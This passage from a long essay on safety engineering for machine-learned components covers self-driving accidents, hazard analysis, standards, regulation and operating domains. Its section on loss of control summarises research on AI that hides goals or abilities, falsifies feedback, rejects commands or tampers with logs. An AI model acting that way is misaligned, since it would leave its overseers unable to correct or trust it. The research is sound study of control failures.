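The argument depends on that judgement. Koopman's calculation is based on each correction removing one kind of surprise. If each correction removed a hundred related kinds, the thousand or so corrections from a billion miles could remove most of the surprises in the second world. Learned components do generalise, which is their main advantage over written rules. But the school buses in Austin are a reason to doubt that they generalise this well, since a stopped school bus is neither rare nor hard to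 describe.

*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that one heavy-tailed curve fits both the everyday variations and the rare dangerous ones in recorded movements of human-driven and automated vehicles. This is some direct evidence that extreme behaviour is more common than a bell curve would suggest, but it does not show how many kinds of situation a car has to handle.

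A heavy tail also does not by itself make a car unacceptable. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, American drivers have slightly more than one fatal accident per 100 million miles. A car that met a surprise every million miles would roughly match that rate if one surprise in a hundred caused a fatal accident. Koopman agrees that developers need to catch enough edge cases, not all of them, but he thinks robotaxis are at least a decade from doing so without help from remote staff. His earlier note, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), concludes that a car also needs a way to detect when it faces a surprise.

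### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but ran into her and stopped with her underneath. Its software registered a collision with the side of the taxi and was programmed to pull over in such cases, so the taxi moved again and dragged her about six metres. Cruise lost its permission to operate in the city. Bloomfield and Rushby think the company's poor initial response to the accident probably contributed to that.

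Pedestrians, collisions and pulling over are all ordinary, and a driver should pull over after a minor bump. Doing so was dangerous here only because the software had no record of a person under the car. A human driver who had just seen her fall would probably have stayed still. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. They expect that training would include other objects there, such as traffic cones, which leaves open whether a network can generalise from a cone to a person. The accident is a good example of the rare situations in the tail, though one accident cannot establish how heavy that tail is.

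### The Uber collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental Uber driving system was travelling at about 44 miles per hour in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US transport accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructed how the software classified her.

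| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
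| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software used the labels to predict movement. It combined an object's earlier positions with a goal typical of its kind, so it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. The sensors detected the woman for more than five seconds, but the software never kept a long enough record of her positions under one label to determine that she was walking across the road.

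Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it consistently tracked the person as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. Uber had programmed the system to delay emergency braking for one second, to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms, and to rely on the operator in the meantime. After that second, the system began to slow the car only gently, because it was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

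Unreliable classification caused only part of this problem. Programmers had written the rules that discarded old positions and delayed the brakes. The unstable labels and discarded positions did more harm together than either would have done alone. Uber later changed the software to keep old positions and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The result is weak evidence about other situations, because the engineers already knew which one they had to handle.

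### Organisational causes

Uber had foreseen that pedestrians in Tempe would cross away from crosswalks, and it relied on a human operator to control the hazard. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Uber also used motorised dummies to train operators for these encounters.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin reacting in time, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising operators poorly and failing to guard against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It traced all three failings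 to a weak safety culture, and criticised Arizona's light oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there.

Uber had removed several protections before the crash. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during tests, because its radar might interfere with Uber's. When a British research centre later recreated the crash with a standard Volvo, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. It had no safety division and no manager whose only job was safety.

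These decisions had practical reasons, but together they left one bored person as the main protection against a perception system that everyone expected to make mistakes. Blaming only the classifier would overlook this, and so would blaming only the operator, since the NTSB's review of research found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

### Why the strain is double

The Ariane 5 loss and the Moerdijk explosion shifted attention from broken parts to interactions between parts that worked as designed. Learned components make component failure a concern again. Bloomfield and Rushby consider current ones unreliable enough to be a significant source of it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) also treats the learned model as an inherently unreliable module.

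Redundancy and common-cause analysis were designed for unreliable parts, but they work best when engineers know how the parts fail, as with a valve that sticks open or shut. A learned classifier can give any wrong label, change it several times a second, or be wrong only near light poles. A second classifier added for redundancy may fail on the same difficult scenes.

Learned components also create more interactions to foresee, partly because they allow machines to do jobs that once needed a person. A driverless taxi has to deal with police officers, cyclists, roadworks and fire engines, while a train on its own track deals mostly with signals and doors. San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency crews, which can cause harm without a collision. Both problems occurred together in Tempe, where an unreliable component kept changing its output and the rest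 of the software lost information with each change.

### Trustworthy components or protected systems

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two responses. Under the *trustworthiness* position, engineers try to make the learned component good enough to rely on through careful training, testing and analysis. Under the *dependability* position, they assume that the component will sometimes fail and protect the system with other parts, preferably simple ones that they fully understand. Most real designs fall between the two, depending on how much the safety argument relies on the learned component.

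Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability end. Engineers have long used similar methods to include purchased software of unknown quality in critical systems. Drawing on Leveson's work, Dobbe (2022) similarly concludes in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that developers should assume their AI system will fail and show that they know how to prevent harm when it does. The case for this position depends largely on how far the methods for making components trustworthy have come.

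*Robustness verification* is the attempt to prove that a network's output stays the same, or stays within limits, for every input in some range. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks that advise drones how to avoid other aircraft. Each network had 300 artificial neurons. One property was that the network advises a sharp right turn if an intruder is close and approaching from the left. These proofs were possible because the inputs were five meaningful numbers, such as distance and speed, so people could write down what the network should do.

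Later tools can handle some image networks with millions of weights, but they mostly prove only that tiny changes to a picture leave its label unchanged. A statistical method, which classifies thousands of noisy copies of each picture, works on larger networks. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used it with networks totalling hundreds of millions of weights, and could guarantee a correct label for 71% of pictures in a standard test. The guarantee covered changes that, if spread evenly over a typical picture, would alter each colour value by about a third of one step on a scale of 0 to 255. Bloomfield and Rushby, in their 2025 revision, report that robustness has not been guaranteed for the object detector of a self-driving car. They add that robustness is not the real goal, because a network can be stable and still give the wrong label.

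Proving that a perception system is accurate requires a description of what its camera would see. In 2021 Sydney Katz and colleagues trained a network to generate runway images for each position of a taxiing aircraft, then verified the aircraft's steering network on those images. The images measured 8 by 16 pixels, and the result depends on how closely they resemble real camera images. In 2026 Senczyszyn and colleagues still described exhaustive verification of learned controllers in safety-critical uses as intractable.

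*Interpretability* researchers try to work out what a network computes. Their methods have been applied to much larger systems, though with weaker results. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic identified millions of internal patterns in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and many of these matched recognisable concepts. The next year, they traced how a smaller commercial model produced particular answers, and gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Such insight could help engineers find faults, but a safety argument also has to cover the other three quarters. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that the field is still some way from the understanding that assurance requires.

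*Guaranteed safe AI*, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, would combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that proves the AI's actions meet the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative. The approach is most practical for writing software, because the definition of a programming language provides an exact model and AI systems already produce programs with machine-checked proofs. For a car, the problem of the missing specification would remain, because someone would have to model how pedestrians behave and define "pedestrian" in a way that a verifier could use.

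The dependability position has a related weakness. An ordinary navigation system with no learned components can check whether a drone has left its permitted airspace. A car has no comparable way to check whether the object ahead is a person, so a guard that perceives well enough to prevent most accidents may itself need a neural network.

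## How are hazard analysis and safety standards being adapted to learned components?

Engineers can analyse a system that contains a learned component by assuming that the component will make errors and working out what happens when it does. Suppose the railway replaces the sensor that detects objects caught between a train's doors with a camera at each doorway. A neural network classifies each image as clear or obstructed. In STPA's terms, the network supplies feedback to the door controller. If the network reports a clear doorway while someone is standing there, the controller's process model is wrong and it gives an unsafe "close" command.

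### A camera on the train door

Some invented figures show the size of the problem. The railway's doors close 500,000 times a day, something is in the way at 1% of closings, and the network misses one obstruction in 10,000:

500,000 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.5 misses a day, or about 180 a year.

A system that recognizes obstructed train doorways with 99.99% accuracy would still close the doors on a person or a bag every other day. Most people would pull free, but someone whose coat is caught in the door when the train leaves can be killed.

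If the railway will accept only one undetected obstruction a year, the network alone could miss at most one in 1.8 million obstructions. By the rule for failure-free tests, demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 5.5 million images of obstructed doorways without a miss, which is as many obstructions as the whole railway has in three years. It is more practical to let the network miss some obstructions and have another part of the system catch them.

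A pressure-sensitive strip on the door edge could be the backup. If it catches 99 of every 100 obstructions the camera misses, about two a year remain. But this assumes the strip works equally well on everything the camera misses. If a tenth of those obstructions are thin objects such as dog leads and bag straps, and the strip detects none of them, about 20 a year remain. The analysts should therefore require a backup that detects thin objects.

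The same reasoning leads to requirements on the data. The training and test images must include leads, straps, walking sticks and small children, in the lighting and crowding of real platforms and from the height and angle of the real cameras. It also leads to a requirement for monitoring. The train should save the image whenever the strip detects something after the camera has reported a clear doorway. These images, about one every other day, give the railway a running estimate of the network's errors, and a sudden rise might be due to dirty lenses or a new style of coat. The estimate leaves out whatever both the camera and the strip miss, so the railway also needs reports from passengers and staff.

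Making the network more cautious also causes more false alarms. If it reports an obstruction at one in every 1,000 closings when the doorway is clear, the doors reopen unnecessarily nearly 500 times a day. Drivers who see this often may start to override the camera, and the analysts would have to treat the override as another control action that can be unsafe.

### STPA for reinforcement learning

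Controllers trained by reinforcement learning choose commands themselves, unlike the door camera, which only classifies images and leaves the choice of command to ordinary software. RL-STPA, the method of Senczyszyn and colleagues, keeps STPA's first step, naming losses and hazards, but changes most of the later steps. The usual control structure reveals little when one network does everything, so the analysts divide the mission into phases and look for unsafe actions in each. They investigate the causes of these actions in a simulator, adding sensor noise, delays or wind until the controller fails. They use the results to limit where the system may operate and to change its training, then repeat the analysis.

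Senczyszyn and colleagues applied STPA to a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They divided its flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and reported results for obstacle avoidance. The drone's neural network has no "avoid" command, so they treated avoidance as if it were one and considered STPA's four types of unsafe control action. The drone might not avoid a tree, might swerve when nothing is there, might react too late, or might not turn hard enough. In calm air and in a wind of 2.25 metres per second, the drone always got past a single tree. It succeeded in 95% of flights in winds of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. A cluster of three trees reduced success to 90% even without wind. Most failures came from turning with the wrong force.

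Testing each phase separately showed where the drone was weak, which a single score for the whole mission could have hidden. The conclusion that it was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second is much less convincing. One flight in 20 failed at that wind speed. Even in calm air, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 25 centimetres on flights that counted as successes. And 20 flights without a crash can only rule out crash rates above about one in seven with 95% confidence. Senczyszyn and colleagues planned to retrain the drone in stronger winds but did not report the outcome. They acknowledge that their tests may miss rare cases, that the simulator may differ from reality, and that people still have to choose the phases.

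### Language models as hazard analysts

STPA takes time and expertise that most software teams lack. Hong and colleagues propose having a language model do much of the listing while developers make the judgements. They tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o on an app that recommends hiking trails. The model helped them identify 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They say they would otherwise have missed the hazard that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions.

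The numbers are a poor measure of the analysis's quality. One of the 50 hazards is that the app lacks a central dashboard, which is a missing remedy rather than a dangerous state. Hong and colleagues then designed measures for poor personalisation, the missing dashboard and the lack of a way to withdraw consent, but not for the hazard that could send a hiker into a storm. The later steps were more useful. When they considered how monitoring could fail, they noticed that nobody was assigned to check the dashboard, so they added automatic alerts and a monthly check on the person responsible.

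Language models did worse without human guidance. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, a University of York study, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA on their own, as well as the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine into an accident. ChatGPT generally did better, but neither model applied systems thinking or built on its earlier answers. This is a serious weakness for STPA, where each step depends on the one before. Newer models may well not have this weakness, since both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Neither study included a blind test on a past accident, like the one at the fertiliser plant. Such a test would be easy to run with language models, provided that the accident was not in their training data.

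### Hazards without a failure: ISO 21448

For cars, the main standard on electronic faults is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a coding error, but a camera network can fail to recognise a person in a yellow raincoat without any malfunction. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise because the specification is inadequate or because a component that works as built does not perform well enough. The Uber collision in Tempe involved both problems, as the system made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk and its labels were unstable. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, but not cyberattacks or deliberate abuse.

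ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The standard applies only to road vehicles, but the door camera can illustrate the idea.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A passenger steps back before the doors close | A strap is too thin for the camera to show |
| Unknown | An untested uniform, which the network happens to handle correctly | A reflection from a wet platform that hides a child |

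Examples for the bottom row can only be filled in with hindsight, because a scenario becomes known as soon as someone writes it down. Developers reduce the set of known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting how the system is used. They search for unknown hazards through testing and then estimate the risk that remains. That estimate is difficult if the road presents many scenarios that are individually rare but collectively common.

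ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can lead to different conclusions about the same hazard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, gives the example of a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. On a similar road beside a motorway, the software mistakes the car's position and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. ISO 26262 rates a hazard by how severe the harm is, how often the situation occurs and how easily people can control it. Here the ratings are low enough that the standard adds no special safety requirements. ISO 21448 still requires further analysis, because someone could be hurt and the driver might not regain control.

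Abbaspour and colleagues use this hazard to derive detailed requirements for the component that recognises motorways. For example, it must calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If the confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within a tenth of a second. This safeguard helps only if the confidence falls when the component is wrong. Another requirement allows one wrong classification in ten hours. At 100 kilometres an hour, that is one in 1,000 kilometres, while their sample target for the whole feature is one undesired event in a million kilometres. The other safeguards would therefore have to make 999 of every 1,000 wrong classifications harmless.

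### A life cycle for learned components: ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance for a car's learned components. It sets out a life cycle in which developers derive safety requirements for a component, turn them into requirements on the data, train and test the component, and monitor it on the road. Throughout, they build an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. They need new approval before releasing any change to the component.

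*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, follows a stop-sign detector through much of this process. The car's safety analysis first sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins derives three requirements for the network from that limit. It must detect a sign in 95% of video frames taken within 80 metres of it, report more than 99% of frames without a sign as having none, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

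These requirements make sense only as part of a larger system. At 30 frames per second, the second requirement allows a false stop sign about every three seconds, so other software has to compare frames before the car brakes. Comparing frames also helps with missed signs, but less than the percentages suggest, because a branch that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next.

Hawkins then restates the requirements in terms developers can use in training. The network must score at least 0.90 on a combined measure of how many signs it finds, how many of its reports are correct, and how well it locates the signs. It must do so across a range of rain, fog, glare, lighting, damage to the sign and objects blocking it. The data must come from a camera like the one on the car, show signs used in Britain, include equal numbers of each sign, and represent every workable combination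 of conditions.

The real data in the example fall short of what is required. The roughly 52,000 images came from Germany. Developers removed signs that Britain does not use, but the data still lacked British signs that Germany does not use. They merged several rare wildlife warnings into one class to even out the numbers, and generated artificial images to make up for a shortage of images showing heavy rain. The requirement to cover every combination is harder still to meet. The listed conditions combine in 1,728 ways, which gives about 74,000 cases across 43 classes of sign, more than the number of images. Some combinations cannot occur, but the developers would still have little or no evidence about many of the rest.

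People who had not worked on the network assembled a separate set of images for the final check, including difficult ones that combined fog, darkness and partly hidden signs. The chosen network kept its score above 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. Because that setting describes a change to an image, someone has to judge what density of real fog it corresponds to. Such a process is valuable because it puts each of these judgements in writing, where a reviewer can dispute it.

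### Rules for aviation and machinery

European aviation regulators are still writing their rules for learned components. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, opened a consultation on a general framework in November 2025. A second proposal, announced for 2026, would apply that framework to the regulations for each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). Such proposals are drafts for comment and are not binding. EASA's terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, link it to the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

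The first proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace reports that it includes networks trained on fixed datasets but leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. A network that spots runway lights could therefore come under the framework long before a controller like the forest drone's. In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA says it expects requirements, robustness tests, monitoring, and controls on how developers select and label data, all within a declared operational domain. This evidence resembles that in ISO/PAS 8800.

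In 2026 the EU changed how it regulates machines with learned safety components. The AI Act was going to apply its own high-risk requirements to these machines, in addition to those in the Machinery Regulation. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July (ERTICO, *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*). The text that the European Parliament (2026) adopted in June, which matches the final law, amends the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and EASA's founding regulation. Requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will now appear only in the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission is to write them, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that remain directly under the Act.

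EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers benefit because they should not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. But until the Commission has written the requirements, the maker of a press that stops when a camera detects a hand cannot know exactly what evidence its network will need. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* adds that much depends on how the rules treat "self-evolving" systems. A network that learned its behaviour but stopped learning before the press left the factory may not count as self-evolving.

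### General-purpose models and the limits of the system

All these standards and proposals assume a component with a known job in a known setting. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model that many companies build into their products, has neither. An analyst can work out when the door camera's report is unsafe by listing the conditions around a train door, but cannot make such a list for a language model's answers, because an answer that is harmless in a novel could be fatal in a hospital.

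*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) argues that safety belongs to a whole system in use, so calling a model safe means nothing without its context, and "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. Like Leveson, Dobbe separates safety from reliability, which a model can have on its own. A highly accurate face-recognition system can help someone persecute a minority, while an unreliable weather forecast need not endanger an aircraft whose pilots receive live measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. Dobbe also draws on Leveson's "curse of flexibility", which is that software has few physical limits, so people keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands the result. For many safety-critical uses, Dobbe recommends simpler models that engineers can analyse.

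This advice suits a train door, but work on the general model is still useful. A hospital can analyse the product it buys, with its own staff and procedures. It cannot inspect or retrain the model inside, and one flaw in that model may affect thousands of products at once. The hospital's analysis therefore needs evidence from the model's developer about errors that would matter in many settings.

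In earlier work, Dobbe argues more broadly that the system to analyse must include the people and institutions around the software. For example, even if developers remove bias from the calculations of a program that predicts where crimes will occur, police who already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily will make more arrests there, and those arrests become the next training data. In the Netherlands, authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud after using a system that classified families by risk. Many fell into debt and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that if the designers had modelled the effect of a false accusation on a family, they would have seen the need for a constraint against unjustified accusations and a proper way to appeal.

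An obvious objection is that such an analysis has no natural end, because every institution answers to another and harms have further effects. Hong and colleagues found that their analysis of a hiking app quickly became unmanageable once they looked beyond severe losses. Dobbe's 2025 paper ranges from model errors to energy use, inequality and the health of democracy.

Dobbe, following Leveson, partly answers this by drawing the boundary around conditions that the designers can at least partly control. This works well for a single organisation, but it does not settle whose control counts, because a software contractor can change a risk score but only a ministry or a parliament can change the right of appeal. In the Dutch case, an analysis for the contractor alone would have left out the most useful remedy. It seems better to give each body its own analysis, limited to what it can change,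 and to require it to pass on the hazards it cannot control. This already happens on the railway when the analysis of the doors produces a requirement for the brakes.

### Loss of control over AI systems

Some researchers now use STAMP to analyze how people could lose control of advanced AI systems. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) start with a loop in which people supervise a system that contains an AI. For each part of the loop, they list how control could weaken. The supervisors' process model may be wrong because tests did not reveal that the AI was pursuing a different goal, or because the AI concealed some of its abilities. The supervisors may also be too slow, or so dependent on the system that they are unwilling to switch it off. The resulting table prompts analysts much as HAZOP's guide words do.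 Barrett and colleagues tried it on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and found that many rows applied.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examine an AI company that lets an AI agent write code for the company's own systems. They built a model of a typical company from public documents and applied three methods to it. The first, STECA, looks for gaps in an early description of a system and produced about 50 findings. For instance, the published documents mention the power to pause or restrict an AI system without stating who holds it. They also name someone who can expand the system's use but nobody who can reduce it. Such a person may exist inside a company, but outsiders cannot check.

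The STPA analysis identified a hazard in which the order to stop the agent comes after it has already done damage, because a warning waited in a queue or approval took too long. The FRAM analysis covered how good controls could weaken through ordinary work. Exceptions to the rules accumulate, and staff remove alarms that have never caught anything. Staff may deploy a new model before anyone adjusts the monitoring. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code may check only whether the two agree. Tests of the model alone would not reveal any of these problems. Several have simple remedies, such as naming the person who can order a pause.

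Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data to show whether the problems exist in any real company, so they present the findings as candidates for companies to check. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and they expect other analysts to draw the system differently. They limited the system to the company itself because including harm to society would have made the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. This choice puts the objection to Dobbe's broad boundary into practice. The drawback is that the worst outcomes people fear from loss of control appear only as notes on the company's own losses.

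A deeper difficulty is that an AI system, unlike a compressed-air tank, may work against its controllers. Barrett and colleagues list cases in which an AI falsifies feedback or rejects a command by treating its supervisor as an impostor, so STPA can at least represent them. But the usual remedy, better feedback, is less useful if the AI can alter that too. The 2026 essay *Engineering a Safer World*, named after Leveson's book, points out that AI could act on every level of the control hierarchy, for example by tampering with a company's logs or lobbying its regulator. The problem is therefore partly one of security. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that FRAM assumes nobody is deliberately trying to evade the controls.

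Barrett and colleagues say that no method of hazard analysis, including STPA, can guarantee to find every hazard or every route to loss of control. They did not compare their approach with others, and they left out self-improving systems and groups of interacting AI agents. They write that there is no evidence yet on whether the approach would work for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general. They suggest that if such a system were uncontrollable, trying to draw its control structure could still help by showing the designers that they should not build it.

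## How does restricting the operating environment make behaviour more predictable?

Hazard analysis usually sets requirements for a machine, but it can also set them for the place where the machine works. If a train's door camera misses thin straps, the railway could use that train only at stations where staff check the doors before departure. The camera system would make as many mistakes as before, but fewer of them could hurt anyone.

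### Safety claims and their conditions

Any claim that a system is safe depends on assumptions about its surroundings. Ariane 4's alignment routine was safe on Ariane 4's trajectory, and a relief valve's record from dry workshops is a good guide only to how it will perform in dry workshops. A complete safety claim therefore has the form "if these conditions hold, the system stays out of hazardous states". Engineers can support it by improving the system or by making sure the conditions hold.

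Restricting the operating conditions can eliminate a hazard, which is the most effective kind of mitigation. For example, a delivery robot that never leaves its warehouse cannot pass a stopped school bus. Restrictions also reduce the amount of testing needed, because each yes-or-no condition that an operator rules out, such as darkness, rain or roadworks, halves the number of combinations to test. Ruling out four conditions leaves a sixteenth of the combinations.

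A restricted environment also contains fewer kinds of surprise. In Koopman's comparison, testing and correction worked well only in the world with few kinds of surprise, and restricting a machine's environment can bring it closer to that world. The restriction does not reduce the failure-free hours needed to support a given target, but testers on a closed track have much better reason to think that their tests resemble real use.

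Restrictions, such as a speed limit, can also make simple protection possible. Suppose a vehicle takes half a second to react and then slows by 3 metres per second every second. It stops in about 12 metres from 25 km/h and about 143 metres from 100 km/h. A basic laser scanner can detect an object 12 metres ahead, so the slower vehicle can brake for it without identifying it. At 100 km/h, the vehicle must identify distant objects and predict their movement, which generally requires a learned component.

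### Fences, tracks and geofences

Many industrial robots are strong enough to kill and cannot detect a person. Factories put them behind a fence, and a switch on the gate cuts the power when the gate opens. The safety argument depends on the fence and the switch. A factory could replace the robot's program with a neural network, and the argument would still hold as long as the arm could not reach past the fence or throw a part over it.

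A fence around an industrial robot restricts its operating environment only while people stay outside. According to OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance and adjustment. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, climbed over the fence to work on a robot without switching it off properly, and its arm killed him.

Driverless shuttles have carried passengers at Tampa airport in Florida since 1971, long before computers could recognise pedestrians. They run on a raised track reserved for shuttles, so nobody crosses their path. They need to measure their speed and position, keep their distance from other shuttles and check their doors. The disadvantages are that the track costs money and the shuttles cannot leave it.

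A *geofence* is a boundary in software. A small program on a drone compares the drone's satellite position with a map and turns the drone back before it crosses the boundary. The program must act nearly 60 metres before the boundary if the drone is flying at 15 metres per second, with a one-second delay, the same braking as above and a position error of 5 metres. A jammed satellite signal or a failed motor can defeat a geofence.

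A manufacturer can also remove a restriction that its software enforces. In January 2025 DJI, the largest manufacturer of drones, used an update to stop blocking flights in restricted zones in the United States and instead show pilots a warning that they can dismiss. DJI argued that responsibility belongs with the pilot. The change replaced a safety device with a warning, which is a weaker measure in the order of mitigations.

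### Enveloping a machine

Roboticists call the space in which a robot works its envelope. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses *enveloping* for the practice of arranging an environment so that a limited machine can succeed in it. His example is the dishwasher. Engineers built a box in which racks and jets of hot water let a very simple machine clean the dishes, instead of building a robot that stands at a sink and handles a sponge. Floridi thinks much of AI's success comes from such arrangements, and warns that people may end up adapting their lives to suit the machines.

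Scott Robbins applied the idea to opaque systems in *AI and the Path to Envelopment* (2020). He would confine opaque algorithms to settings where they can work without harming people, rather than demand that developers make every algorithm transparent. This still requires knowing what data the developers trained the system on, what inputs it receives, what it is for, what outputs it can produce and where its boundaries lie. Engineers can know all of this about the railway's door camera without understanding its weights.

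Envelopment works best when the system's owner controls the space. A railway can install platform doors, but a taxi company can only choose which city streets to use and when, and other people keep changing those streets.

### Operational design domains

Engineers call such a choice an *operational design domain* (ODD), meaning the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed and approved to operate. The usual definition comes from SAE International, an engineering society, and covers geography, weather, time of day, and features of the road and traffic. SAE also grades automation by level. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains that a Level 4 system does all the driving within its domain and must stop safely by itself if something goes wrong.

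Operating domains can be very narrow. In 2023 California approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which lets the driver stop watching the road, for certain highways in daylight at up to 40 miles per hour. The permit excluded construction zones, heavy rain and flooded roads, among other conditions.

A list of excluded conditions protects people only if its terms are precise. "Heavy rain" has to be defined as a rainfall rate, or as a distance at which the sensors can still detect a person. The car must also recognise when it is leaving its operating domain. If it meets an excluded condition once every 1,000 miles and its software misses 1% of them, it will drive outside the domain without responding once every 100,000 miles. A fleet that covers a million miles a week would do this ten times a week, each time in conditions that the safety argument does not cover.

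The car also needs a safe response. A train can usually stop, but a car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new hazard, and a response that is safe for one car may not be safe when hundreds of cars make it at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis sent so many requests for confirmation to remote staff that some stood still at junctions and blocked traffic.

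### Flood water: detection without a safe response

Waymo's 2026 recalls involved problems with both recognition and response. A recall of driverless cars usually means new software or new limits on their use, because the company owns the fleet and doesn't need to bring the cars into a garage. Waymo reports each recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

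On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The filing describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads and warns that a car could lose control in the water. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles.

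Perception had worked well enough here, but the response was faulty. Waymo narrowed the operating domain the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep the fleet away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May.

The interim remedy took hours, whereas teaching a car to judge the depth of water may take months. It also replaced interpreting camera images with checking the forecast, which is easier. However, a forecast cannot predict a burst water main, so the cars will still encounter some floods without warning.

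### Freeway construction zones: a boundary the cars did not recognise

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars identified and responded to closures.

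On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered active roadworks. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. New software recognised construction zones better, ranked them above other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also arranged more help from remote staff. It began the update on 16 June, started to resume freeway service on 25 June and had the software on every driverless car by 29 June.

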